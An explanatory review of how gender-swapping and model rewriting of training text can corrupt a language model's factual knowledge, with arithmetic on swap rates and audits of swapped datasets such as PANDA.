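# How rewriting training text to remove harmful terms can corrupt a model's factual knowledge

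## How training text is rewritten and how models learn facts from it

A language model is a program that learns to assign probabilities to words from a large collection of text. Developers sometimes alter that text before training. They swap "he" and "she", replace words they consider offensive or exclusionary, or have another language model rephrase whole passages, hoping the trained model will repeat fewer stereotypes and less abuse. But models also learn facts from these sentences. An editing rule that weakens the association between "nurse" and "she" may also weaken the one between "queen" and "she", and a rule that swaps "king" and "queen" can make a true sentence about a real monarch false. How much the edits damage the model's factual knowledge depends on the kind of edit, how much of the text it changes, and what the model learned elsewhere.

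### Learning facts by predicting words

Language models are trained to fill gaps in text. In next-word prediction, the gap comes at the end. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) explains that the model takes the start of a sentence and computes how likely each word is to come next. In masked prediction, the gap can be anywhere, as in "Marie Curie was born in ___ in 1867". After each guess, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word actually in the text. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. The procedure treats facts the same way as grammar, so if "Warsaw" often fills the gap in the Marie Curie sentence, the model learns to treat "Warsaw" as probable there.

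In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, and resumed training with passages about invented things mixed in, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon. Each exposure raised the probability of the right words almost at once, and the gain then faded as the model trained on other text. Ten identical copies of a passage produced larger gains than ten paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and the two ended at a similar level. After training on paraphrases, the model improved nearly as much on reworded test sentences as on the original wording. These results suggest that a model retains a fact when the small gains from repeated exposure add up faster than they fade. If an edit replaces a word in a sentence, training on that sentence raises the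 probability of the replacement instead of the original word.

Repetition therefore matters a good deal. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked some 8,900 of the answers. Among 16 of those models, model size and the volume of literature on the topic accounted for 60 percent of the variation in accuracy. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained small models on Wikipedia alone. The models correctly answered 7.4 percent of a set of factual questions, but 66 percent of those whose subject and answer often occur together in the text. They also learned facts better from passages that named a person or thing than from passages that used a pronoun or a phrase such as "the team", so removing names may make facts harder to learn. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact as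 present whenever its subject and object share a sentence, even if the sentence does not state how they are related. This measure is crude, but it is close to the information available during training.

Models also learn the meanings of words from text. In a blog post, Bryson (2016) argued that a word's meaning is how it is used, so prejudice is learned along with definitions. The research behind the post, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016), tested word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that appear near it. Embeddings computed from web text reproduced harmless human associations about flowers and insects, and troubling ones about race and gender. They also reproduced associations that matched reality, such as the shares of men and women in different careers. The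 text has no labels that would let a training procedure tell these three kinds of association apart.

The effect of edited text also depends on when the model trains on it. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from billions or trillions of words of general text. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a much smaller collection chosen for a particular purpose. Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, fine-tuned the model BERT on as few as ten edited passages. Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, used about half a million words and word pieces because their full collection of 250 million would have exceeded their computing budget. Rewritten pretraining text can keep an association from forming, whereas rewritten fine-tuning text works against associations the model already has. Facts learned in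 pretraining may well survive a clumsy edit to the fine-tuning text, so a reassuring result from a small fine-tuning experiment may not hold for pretraining.

### Three ways to rewrite, and the alternative of deleting

Lu and colleagues introduced counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). They compiled a dictionary of gendered pairs, such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen, and added to the training collection a copy of its sentences with the paired words swapped. For example, if the original collection contains "the woman cleaned the kitchen", the new one also contains "the man cleaned the kitchen". The aim is to break the association between gendered words and words like "kitchen" or "doctor", whose meaning has no gender. Because a swap would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth", which is nonsense, Lu and colleagues exempted gendered words that refer to the same person as a proper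 name.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that this exemption strengthens stereotypes, because a sentence about a powerful executive called Tom would appear twice in the collection with its "he" unchanged. They proposed swapping first names as well, using fixed pairs drawn from the 2,500 most frequent American names of each gender. This does no harm when the person is anonymous, but it makes a sentence about a historical person name somebody else.

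The same researchers introduced counterfactual data substitution (CDS), which targets the same associations without making copies. A program swaps the gendered words in each document with a probability of one half. "The woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen" in about half of the documents that contain it, and those documents lose the original sentence. Hall Maudslay and colleagues preferred CDS because duplicated text has unnatural statistics (almost every word count is an even number). For preserving facts, however, CDA has an advantage, because it keeps the true sentence alongside the altered version.

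The results depend heavily on which word pairs are in the dictionary. The list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) pairs "manager" with "manageress" and "masters" with "mistresses". The program swaps listed words wherever they occur, so "chess masters" would become "chess mistresses".

In word-list substitution, a program replaces each listed word with a fixed alternative, never the reverse, and ignores the word's meaning in context. Bartl and Leavy compiled 692 pairs, such as "fireman" and "fire fighter", or "hitman" and "assassin". Their program changed "He told newsmen at the scene" to "He told reporters at the scene", and a second program then changed "He" to "They". They wanted to remove needless gender marking and the use of male forms as the default; other lists target slurs and obscenities. Bartl and Leavy left words inside proper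 names unchanged and removed false matches such as "german", "ramen" and "zimmerman" from their search for words ending in "-man". Thakur and colleagues tried a much blunter version, in which "he", "she" and "boy" all become "person". They acknowledged that their approach cannot recognise sentences that make sense for only one gender, such as one about a woman who needs a gynecologist. They also advised against applying their phrase substitutions to an entire dataset.

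In model rewriting, a language model rephrases text to remove unwanted content while keeping the rest. In *Generative Data Refinement*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) formally define the goal as finding, for each text x, the rewrite y that is closest to x while meeting some criterion, for example that it contains no private data or no toxic language. The formula does not specify how to measure distance, and a small distance does not guarantee the same facts, since changing a name or date barely changes most measures of textual similarity. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) includes a rewriting instruction used to build a research dataset. The model is told to replace "mother" or "father" with "parent", and "Mary" with a neutral name such as "Alex". "Mary phoned her mother" would become "Alex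 phoned their parent", which is grammatical and gender-neutral, but if Mary was a real person, the information about her is lost.

Deleting text is the older alternative to rewriting it. Jiang and colleagues describe pipelines in which detectors flag documents that probably contain personal data and developers then drop those documents entirely; rewriting is appealing because it keeps the rest of the document. Some current systems do both. The basic prompt in *UltraX* (2026) instructs a model to discard a text that has no informational value and otherwise to make only the necessary changes. Deleting a sentence removes one exposure to a fact, and with enough deletions the model will not learn it, whereas rewriting a sentence can give the model evidence for a false claim.

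### Factual gender and stereotype

A method that aims to remove stereotypes and keep facts must distinguish between them. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) illustrates the distinction with two unfinished sentences. After "The king laughed because", a model should give "he" a high probability, since a king is male by definition. After "The salesperson laughed because", a preference for "he" reflects only a statistical pattern in the text. The first link is factual gender, which follows from a word's meaning or from a known fact, and the second is a stereotypical association. Factual gender also includes knowledge about individuals, which a model needs to name Maria Skłodowska-Curie as the first woman to win a Nobel Prize.

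Names make gender knowledge harder to separate from gender bias. Veloso and Schütze (2026) count "Mary" followed by "she" as factual in *GKnow*, a set of test prompts for both, but concede that guessing gender from a name can be wrong.

Occupations are harder still. Wells (2026), in *Men make up larger share of nursing workforce as demand remains strong*, cites US government data showing that men made up nearly 12 percent of the country's nurses in 2023. A model that expects "she" after "the nurse" will therefore usually be right about US nurses. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found that the gender associations of occupations in text track women's actual share of those jobs, decade by decade. Whether such an association is bias or knowledge depends on the question. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, separate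 questions of fact, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation, from questions of value and from bare associations. They count a prompt like "The woman worked as" as a bare association because it does not specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. They add that an association between women and shopping may look harmful yet be necessary for recognising the stereotype. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that forcing models to treat groups identically may produce serious factual errors.

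One can reasonably treat the 12 percent figure for men as a fact about nurses as a group that does not determine the gender of one unnamed nurse. A model could then state the proportion correctly and still assign equal probability to "he" and "she" in a story. But both behaviours depend on overlapping patterns in the text, and whether an edit can change one without affecting the other has to be tested. Some edits change the statistic directly. For example, swapping the gendered words in the sentence about nurses makes women, rather than men, nearly 12 percent of the profession.

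### Damage and its lookalikes

An error in the training text is not yet an error in the model. Damage to the model's knowledge can take three forms.

- A **false belief** is a wrong statement about the world that the model treats as more likely than the right one, consistently across wordings. An example would be a model that, however one phrases the question, prefers the statement that Skłodowska-Curie was a man.
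- A **broken definition** is a lost or wrong link between a word and its meaning. *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports that "spinster" was missing from its swap list, so the program changed the pronoun in such sentences and left the noun. A model that trained on enough of them could lose the link between "spinster" and "woman".
- An **incoherent association** is a learned link between words that fits no consistent account of the world. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the pattern "Elizabeth ... he ... king", in which name and pronoun disagree.

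Two other changes can look like these on a test. A model may become less confident, so that it still prefers the right word but by a smaller margin. Or it may become worse at language in general and lose probability to words that do not fit at all. Invented numbers for the word after "The queen laughed because" show the difference:

| State of the model | "she" | "he" | all other words |
|---|---|---|---|
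| Unaltered | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Less confident | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Worse at language | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Broken definition of "queen" | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

A test that records only the probability of "she" shows a fall in all three altered models, so it cannot distinguish them. Veloso and Schütze avoid this problem by reporting the expected word, the opposite word and a third option separately. *DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) scores gender knowledge by the average size of the gap between the probabilities of male and female words in sentences where the context fixes the gender. This score ignores the gap's direction, so a model that strongly favours the wrong gender would score as well as one that strongly favours the right one.

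Zakizadeh and colleagues did check for general decline in distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. These models had scored poorly on gender knowledge, so the researchers counted how often each model's first guess was a gendered word of any kind, right or wrong. The rate was 80 percent for the standard BERT model and 58 percent for its distilled version. At least part of the apparent loss of gender knowledge was therefore a decline in the ability to fill in blanks.

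A model can have good general scores and still recall facts poorly, though. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tracked a small Llama model through 100 passes over the same documents. The model's error in predicting the documents' words fell and then levelled off, while its recall of facts peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed.

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether rewriting causes such damage, each covering a different part of the process from editing text to training a model. Word counts can show which associations an edited collection contains, but not which of them a model will learn. Reading the edited text shows that false sentences exist and how common they are. Tests of trained models can detect lost knowledge if they rule out other problems that look like it, but the cause may remain uncertain if the training changed in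 more than one way. Researchers can also change a model's weights directly to learn whether a stereotype and a fact depend on the same parts of the model, though this does not test the effect of changing text. Training on deliberately altered facts comes closest to proving cause, because the researcher knows exactly which statements are false and how often they occur, but the planted errors may be more uniform than those produced by real rewriting. Comparing model-written rewrites with their originals measures factual drift, the change in factual content between the two, and a further training experiment is needed to find out whether that drift affects a model's knowledge.

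## What swapping words does to the statistics of a text collection

Swapping changes how often words occur together, and simple arithmetic predicts by how much. Suppose a program swaps the gendered words in a share r of the texts, which it picks at random. Take a context that contains no word on the swap list, such as "___ gave birth", and let p be the share of cases in which "she" rather than "he" fills the gap. After the swap, "she" appears in the unswapped texts that always had it and in the swapped texts that used to have "he":

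new share of "she" = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p)

By the same reasoning, the new share of "he" is (1 − r)(1 − p) + rp. The difference between the two shares is

new gap = (1 − 2r)(2p − 1)

where 2p − 1 is the gap before the swap. Swapping therefore multiplies the gap by (1 − 2r). CDA with a full copy doubles the collection, and exactly half of the resulting texts are swapped ones, so r = 1/2 and the gap vanishes.

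Suppose that in a text collection, "gave birth" occurs with "she" 990 times and with "he" 10 times (in texts about seahorses, say, or in figures of speech), while "the nurse said" occurs with "she" 900 times and with "he" 100 times. If the program swaps the pronouns in a tenth of the texts, 99 of the 990 uses of "she" with "gave birth" become "he" and one of the 10 uses of "he" becomes "she", which leaves 892 with "she" and 108 with "he".

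| Share of texts swapped (r) | Gap multiplied by | "she" with "gave birth" | "she" with "the nurse said" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 89.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 74.5% | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The factor (1 − 2r) depends only on the swap rate, so it is the same in both columns, and no rate can weaken the stereotype about nurses without also weakening the fact about birth. Even a low rate is a poor compromise. Before the swap, "she" was 99 times as common as "he" with "gave birth"; at r = 0.1 it is only about 8 times as common. For "nurse", the ratio falls from 9 to about 4.6. Measured in odds, light swapping most weakens associations that had almost no exceptions, and factual gender associations tend to be of that kind.

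When each document has an even chance of a swap, CDS has the same average effect as CDA, but the two differ for rare facts. CDA always leaves equal numbers of the true and false versions. With CDS, if only one document states a fact, there is a 50% chance that only the false version will remain. If three documents state it, the false version outnumbers the true one half the time and is the only version one time in eight. If a thousand documents state it, the false version's share will usually be within about three percentage points of half.

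Some programs swap words in one direction only. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) describes a plain method, distilled from earlier work, that replaces words for the over-represented group with words for the under-represented one, with a probability of one half. In most English text the over-represented group is men, so about half of the occurrences of "he" become "she", and no "she" changes. The share of "she" with "gave birth" would rise from 99 to 99.5 percent, while a context such as "treated for prostate cancer", with 990 men and 10 women, would end up with 495 men and 505 women.

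### Why "king" keeps "he" and "pregnant" loses "she"

The calculation above applies to contexts without listed words. When the context contains one, the swap changes both words together. "The king said he" becomes "the queen said she", which is equally good English. Suppose "king" occurs with "he" 950 times and with "she" 50 times, and "queen" occurs with "she" 900 times and with "he" 100 times. After a full-copy CDA, "king" occurs with "he" 950 + 900 = 1,850 times and with "she" 150 times, so "he" has a share of 92.5 percent. "She" has the same share for "queen". Each word keeps its strong association with the matching pronoun, but the original difference between their shares, 95 and 90 percent, is averaged out.

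Swapping damages the links between listed and unlisted words, but leaves links between two unlisted words, such as "pregnant" and "midwife", unchanged. "Pregnant" is not on the list that Lu and colleagues published, and it could hardly be, because it has no male counterpart. Hall Maudslay and colleagues make the same point about "breastfeed" and "uterus". Swapping therefore removes the link between "she" and "pregnant" along with the link between "she" and "nurse". If names are not on the list, "Elizabeth" likewise ends up occurring equally often with "queen" and "king". Replacing "queen" with "king" in a text about bees also produces the false claim that a king lays eggs.

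A test made up of pairs like king and queen, or nephew and niece, would miss all of this, because every word in the test is on the list.

The definitions survive only if every word also has its partner on the list and every listed word has a single sense. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, by Tokpo and Calders (2023), reports that the widely used dictionary of Hall Maudslay and colleagues lacks "herself" and "himself". Swapping therefore turned a sentence about Laura "teaching herself" Python into one about Anthony "teaching herself" Python. In the calculation, "herself" is an unlisted word, so swapping evens out its preference for "she" over "he". The resulting association is incoherent, though it concerns grammar rather than any fact about the world.

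Swapping words that have several senses corrupts definitions. Lu and colleagues pair "sire" with "dam", as horse breeders do, and "daddies" with "mummies". If a program applies those pairs everywhere, the resulting collection will use "sire" for a barrier across a river as often as "dam", and will use "daddies" for embalmed bodies.

### Sparing sentences about named people

If the rate r cannot separate facts from stereotypes, a rule has to do so by making r smaller in some sentences than in others. The original CDA of Lu and colleagues has such a rule, which exempts named people. It relies on coreference, which is information about which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. If "Elizabeth", "the queen" and "she" refer to the same person, the program leaves every gendered word in that group unchanged because the group contains a proper noun. The program uses part-of-speech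 tags to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

The veto removes the "King Elizabeth" error wherever the coreference information is right. Lu and colleagues used a dataset with coreference labels for their coreference experiments. Ordinary text has no such labels, so when Hall Maudslay and colleagues applied the rule to Wikipedia, they had to use software to infer which words refer to the same person or thing. Each link the software misses between a name and a pronoun can let a false sentence through.

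The rule does not protect facts about unnamed people. "The patient was pregnant, and she" contains no proper noun, so its copy refers to the pregnant patient as "he". Let v be the share of sentences in a context that the rule spares, and assume that the spared sentences have the same mix of "she" and "he" as the rest. With a full copy, the share of swapped sentences in that context is r = (1 − v)/2, so the fraction of the gap between "she" and "he" that survives is 1 − 2r = v.

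That can preserve a stereotype better than a fact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of the sentences about giving birth name the mother, while 60 percent of the sentences about executives name the executive. The link between birth and "she" then keeps 30 percent of the original gap between "she" and "he", and the share of "she" falls from 99 to about 65 percent. The link between executives and "he" keeps 60 percent of its gap. Whether a sentence names someone depends on who gets into the news, which is only loosely related to whether an association is a fact or a stereotype.

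Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that the veto strengthens stereotypes such as the one in the sentence about Tom the executive. This is true of the raw count, but the share of "he" among executives rises only if the sentences about unnamed executives leaned towards "she" to begin with. Otherwise, the veto leaves the stereotype in place while many other associations around it weaken. The results of Lu and colleagues are consistent with this. In their language model, swapping with the veto cut a measure of occupational bias by 46 percent, while swapping everything cut it by 85 percent.

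### Swapping the names as well

Hall Maudslay and colleagues dropped the veto and added first names to the swap list, which meant choosing a partner for each name. Matching names by frequency alone could pair "Taylor", which is common for both girls and boys, with "John", which is almost entirely male. Every male Taylor would then become John, leaving his gender unchanged. Matching by how strongly a name belongs to one gender could pair the very common "James" with the rare "Sybil". Sybil would then appear mostly where James used to be, in contexts typical of men, and become a new marker of them. The researchers therefore plotted each name by how many American boys and girls had received it, and used the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the smallest total distance between partners. They also used software that recognises names in context, to avoid swapping "rose", "amber" and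 "mark" when these are ordinary words.

This removes the clash between name and pronoun without coreference resolution, and it treats the sentence about Tom like any other. Swapping whole documents also keeps a person's gender consistent across sentences. Names are now on the protected side described above. "Elizabeth" and "she" change together, so the link between them survives.

Swapping first names can corrupt what a text says about a particular person, because surnames, dates and achievements are not on the list and stay the same. If the list happened to pair "Marie" with "Carl", half of the documents on the discovery of polonium would credit Carl Curie, and the gap between the two first names would vanish by the same arithmetic as before. The resulting text is coherent, so the error is harder to spot than "King Elizabeth". A model would then be trained on evidence for two discoverers,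 Marie Curie and a fictitious Carl Curie.

Pairing words automatically can make matters worse. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) starts from the single pair "she" and "he" and uses a program to find the other pairs in a body of text. The resulting list turns "Henry", "Richard" and "Thomas" all into "Elizabeth", turns "Elizabeth" into "John", and pairs "Jesus" with "Mary". It also gives "female" as the counterpart of "human". Because these pairs are not one-to-one, the averaging that protects "king" and "he" no longer works. The swapped text would credit Elizabeth with the deeds of several kings and credit John with hers. *FairFlow* then runs a correction step on the swapped text, but that step looks for improbable words, and a sentence about the wrong monarch may contain none.

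### Languages in which the whole phrase must change

English marks gender on few words. In Spanish, the article, noun and adjective in "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) are all masculine, so a program that replaces only the noun produces the ungrammatical "el ingeniera experto". In Hebrew, the verb may have to change too. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, devised a method that also changes the other words in the sentence that must agree.

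It has four steps. Software first parses the sentence into a tree that links each word to the word it depends on, and gives each word a tag for properties such as gender and number. The program then changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person. Next, a statistical model works out which other tags must follow. It scores a whole sequence of tags m by multiplying together a factor for each link in the tree:

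Pr(m) ∝ ∏ φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

Here ψ is high when the tags of two linked words agree as their parts of speech and grammatical relation require, for example when an adjective matches its noun. The factor φ is greater than one when a word keeps its original tag, which discourages needless changes. A separate model then produces the word forms that match the new tags, such as "experta" for "experto". The researchers could train all this on ordinary parsed text, without examples of correctly swapped sentences.

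Excluding the noun that the program changed on purpose, about 90 percent of the word forms were correct in Spanish and 87 percent in Hebrew. The mistakes were mostly omissions. The program found 74 percent of the tags that needed changing in Spanish and 62 percent in Hebrew.

Zmigrod and colleagues also trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences per language, with and without swapped copies. The model trained on the original Spanish text gave the correct opening "El ingeniero bueno" a log-probability of −27.6 and the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" −32.2. After naive swapping, the figures were −27.8 and −27.1, so the ungrammatical version had become slightly more likely. We would expect this from the calculation, because "el" and "bueno" were not on the swap list and the two nouns now occurred beside them about equally often. With the agreement model, the correct version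 was again more likely, at −28.5 against −33.5.

The program still makes errors. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may make "ingeniero" feminine but leave "escritor" masculine, because two nouns joined by "and" need not share a gender and the program has no coreference information to show that both refer to one person. It also cannot tell whether "alemán" means a German man or the German language.

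More important for factual knowledge, the agreement model uses only the syntax tree and the parts of speech, not the words themselves. It would turn "la ingeniera está embarazada" into "el ingeniero está embarazado", a grammatical Spanish sentence about a pregnant man. Because the words agree in gender, the false sentence looks more like normal text than it would without agreement.

Swapping the gender of each word separately may even harm definitions. For sentences with several nouns that refer to people, Zmigrod and colleagues generated every combination of genders. If "king" and "man" were both on the list of words to swap, "the king is a good man" would yield four sentences, including "the king is a good woman" and "the queen is a good man". Across the four, "king" would appear as often with "woman" as with "man", whereas swapping all listed words at once would keep "king" with "man"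 and "queen" with "woman".

### Later rules, from learned rewriting to checks for truth

Since 2023, researchers have tried to replace fixed lists with trained models. Tokpo and Calders (2023) start with ordinary dictionary swaps, then use one model to flag words that are improbable in context and another to replace them. They then train a text generator on pairs of original and repaired sentences, penalizing it when its output still reads as the original gender. This can handle "herself" and degrees that a dictionary has changed from "Bachelor" to "Spinster". But the method checks only whether a sentence is probable and whether its gender has changed, so the false sentence "Carl Curie discovered polonium" passes. If a swap produces a pregnant "he", the repair might well replace "pregnant" with something more usual for men, making the sentence plausible but losing its original information.

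In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) worry instead that swapped sentences no longer resemble the text the model learned from, and that this harms its general command of language. They ask a larger model to rephrase each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the sentences whose meaning the model in training is most uncertain about, such as the most uncertain 30 percent. To estimate this uncertainty, they sample several rephrasings, group those that imply one another, and measure how widely the probability spreads over the groups. A false sentence still scores well on this measure if its meaning is clear, and the added context may include more false statements that support it.

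Görge and colleagues come closer to a rule about facts with their more careful method, which skips any sentence that contains a year between 1000 and 2029 or a word from a list that includes "president", "election", "war" and "died". A language model usually picks the replacement word, and the method then uses another prompt to check whether the changed sentence is grammatical and factually correct. That prompt includes "The man is pregnant" as an example to reject. A human judge rated the decision to swap or leave alone as correct in 77 of 100 sentences about gender, compared with 40 for the plain method.

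The safeguards limit how much the careful method can correct. It changed only about 1,300 sentences for age and 1,200 for religion, and reduced the imbalance between groups by just 6 and 7 percent, respectively. Görge and colleagues suggest that this is because English sentences contain "he" and "she" whether or not gender matters to the topic, whereas writers seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it does.

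Even so, the check misses some facts. One sentence in their data concerns a billionaire technology investor who says "he" has the backing for a plan to split California into six states. Both methods changed "he" to "she". The sentence describes a particular man, but it has no name, year or political keyword, and a woman could propose such a plan, so a check of this sentence alone would find no reason to reject the change. The method also alters sentences individually before returning them to the document, so a person may change gender halfway through. The whole-document swaps of Hall Maudslay and colleagues avoid this problem.

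Researchers who build test questions, rather than training text, have written more explicit rules.

- *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models in emergency medicine, excludes 22 cases from its gender swaps because they involve pregnancy or ovarian, cervical, testicular or prostate complaints.
- *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) includes a prompt for swapping genders in personal stories. When a male narrator with a pregnant wife becomes a woman with a husband, the prompt requires the narrator to become the pregnant one. If no consistent version exists, the model must answer "shift not logical". Moving the pregnancy to another person keeps biology intact in an anonymous story, but in a news report it would be a new falsehood.
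- Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct answer requires. Their training then pushes a model towards equally good answers only where it does not.

The labels from Demir and colleagues provide the kind of information that the swap rate lacks. But they apply to a model's answers and cover a few thousand prompts, which an automated pipeline labelled under a policy written with domain experts. Labelling pretraining text would require a similar judgement for every sentence with a gendered word, and many of those judgements, like the one about the investor, depend on knowing who the sentence is about.

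### Where the counts stop predicting the model

These counts describe the text collection, but a trained model does more than reproduce them. When Lu and colleagues swapped everything, the gap in the counts should have disappeared, yet 15 percent of their bias measure remained. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 words that had leaned strongly towards one gender before the swap, then tested it on 4,000 others. On Wikipedia, it sorted 88.9 percent of them correctly by gender, even after their own name-swapping treatment. Much of this is probably because swapping doesn't change unlisted words, so words typical of women's lives still occur near one another. A model trained on such text could therefore learn a good deal about pregnancy but lack the evidence that it happens to women.

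Models also use context beyond a single phrase. In "the queen was pregnant, and ___", the word "queen" still predicts "she" after swapping, because both words are swapped together. A model may therefore behave normally on a full sentence about a pregnant queen, even though it has seen as many pregnant kings as pregnant queens. The loss of information should be greatest where the only clue to gender is a name or a word that isn't on the swap list.

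Fine-tuning weakens the prediction further, because the model has already learned from unswapped text. Suppose pretraining included the 1,000 invented sentences about giving birth, and fine-tuning added 20 evenly balanced ones. In the pooled counts, "she" appears in 1,000 of 1,020 cases, so its share falls only from 99 to 98 percent. Pooling understates the effect of recent and repeated text, however, and Görge and colleagues, who made ten training passes through their data, did see some gender associations shift. They also suggest that their 18.7 million words and word pieces may have been too few to override what the models had already learned.

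## Errors found by reading gender-swapped text

Word counts can predict how much a swap will weaken the link between "she" and "gave birth", but someone has to read the swapped sentences to find out how many are wrong. Few researchers have done this, and the error rates they report range from about 4 percent to about 45 percent, largely because they counted different things as errors.

### A check of 500 sentences

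In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues used gender-swapped text to train small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their program used a dictionary to replace gendered words in web pages and left people's names alone. The researchers acknowledged that this method doesn't guarantee correct grammar or facts, so they read 500 randomly chosen sentences of the output. They judged 22 (4.4 percent) incorrect. Given the sample size, the rate in the whole collection is probably between 3 and 7 percent.

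Most of the errors were mismatches between a name and a pronoun. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia had an interesting outing "as she only allowed 1 hit". The name and pronoun disagree, and the real Garcia is a man. The researchers do not say which of these faults they counted, or whether they checked facts about real people. If they looked only for sentences that read badly, they would have missed many false ones, such as "Garcia said she was pleased with the result", which would look fine to a reader who does not follow baseball. It is safest to read the 4.4 percent as a rate of visible errors, because the rate of false statements about real people could be a good deal higher.

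These errors also cluster within articles. An article about Garcia would probably call him "she" throughout, while another article might contain no errors. Clustering therefore leaves more articles intact than independent errors would. If each swapped sentence had an independent 4.4 percent chance of being wrong, an article with 20 of them would contain at least one error 59 percent of the time. But a model trained on the clustered errors is trained many times on the same false gender for the same person.

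### Passages that people rewrote by hand

Rule-based programs make grammatical mistakes too. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, show one that turned "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" into "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek". They paid people to write good examples to train a model that could rewrite whole passages properly.

PANDA is a dataset of 98,583 passages, each paired with a rewrite. The originals come from Wikipedia, novels, film reviews and collections of test questions. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers produced the rewrites in three stages. One worker marked the words that reveal a person's gender, race or age. Another recorded which group each word denotes. A third changed one marked word to refer to a different group, changed every other reference to that person to match, and kept the rest as close to the original as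 possible. About 70 percent of the rewrites change gender, about 15 percent change race and about 15 percent change age.

Qian and colleagues used these pairs to fine-tune the language model BART, and called the result the perturber. The perturber takes a passage, a word in it and a target group, and writes a new version of the passage. Its rewrites were closer to the human rewrites than the output of two rule-based programs was.

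One of the passages describes Queen Victoria shortly before her marriage, when convention required her to live with her mother. The task was to change "her" to a man. The crowdworker and the perturber both wrote about a "King Victor", who lives with his mother, complains about it to Melbourne (then prime minister) and takes an interest in the education of Albert, his future husband. Britain never had a King Victor, but the pronouns agree, the prose is fluent, and the people and places around him are real.

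The workers had followed their instructions, which told them to change names where appropriate, and a king called Victoria would have been odd. Qian and colleagues add that "King Jacob" would have been equally acceptable. Such variety may limit the damage to a model, since no single false name is repeated often, but each version replaces a true passage about Victoria. The researchers replaced the original passages with the rewrites when they prepared training text for their own language model, FairBERTa.

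The perturber also processed text in stretches of 256 words and word pieces, with a word and target group picked at random for each. A long article could therefore describe Queen Victoria in one stretch and King Victor in the next, even if each stretch is coherent on its own.

### An expert audit of PANDA

Four experts audited 300 randomly chosen examples from PANDA, with two experts reading each one. Qian and colleagues counted a problem as present if at least one of the two noted it, and they also reported how often the two agreed. By this count, 44.7 percent of the examples had a changed fact. If the agreement rates cover all 300 examples, the two experts disagreed about changed facts in 26.0 percent of them, so both noted a changed fact in 18.7 percent (44.7 − 26.0).

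| Problem | At least one expert noted it | The two experts agreed | Both noted it (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite changes a known fact | 44.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% |
| Rewrite is incomplete or incorrect | 25.7% | 84.0% | 9.7% |
| First worker marked an unsuitable word | 18.7% | 88.0% | 6.7% |
| Typos or unnatural wording | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.3% |
| Passage wrongly left as it was | 3.7% | 96.7% | 0.3% |

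Changed facts are the most common problem on either count, and the one the experts disagreed about most. An expert has to know a fact to notice that it has changed. The category is also hard to define. For example, it includes a rewrite that turns a "black Austin Powers" into an Asian one, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that changes a fact about the film character.

Some false statements appear in other rows. One worker was supposed to change only the gender in a film review but also replaced "Spielberg" with "Jenkins". Qian and colleagues list this as a needless change, but it also credits someone else with Spielberg's work. In a passage where the worker failed to change a child's age as instructed, the parents' years at Boston College changed from 2003–2007 to 2003–2009.

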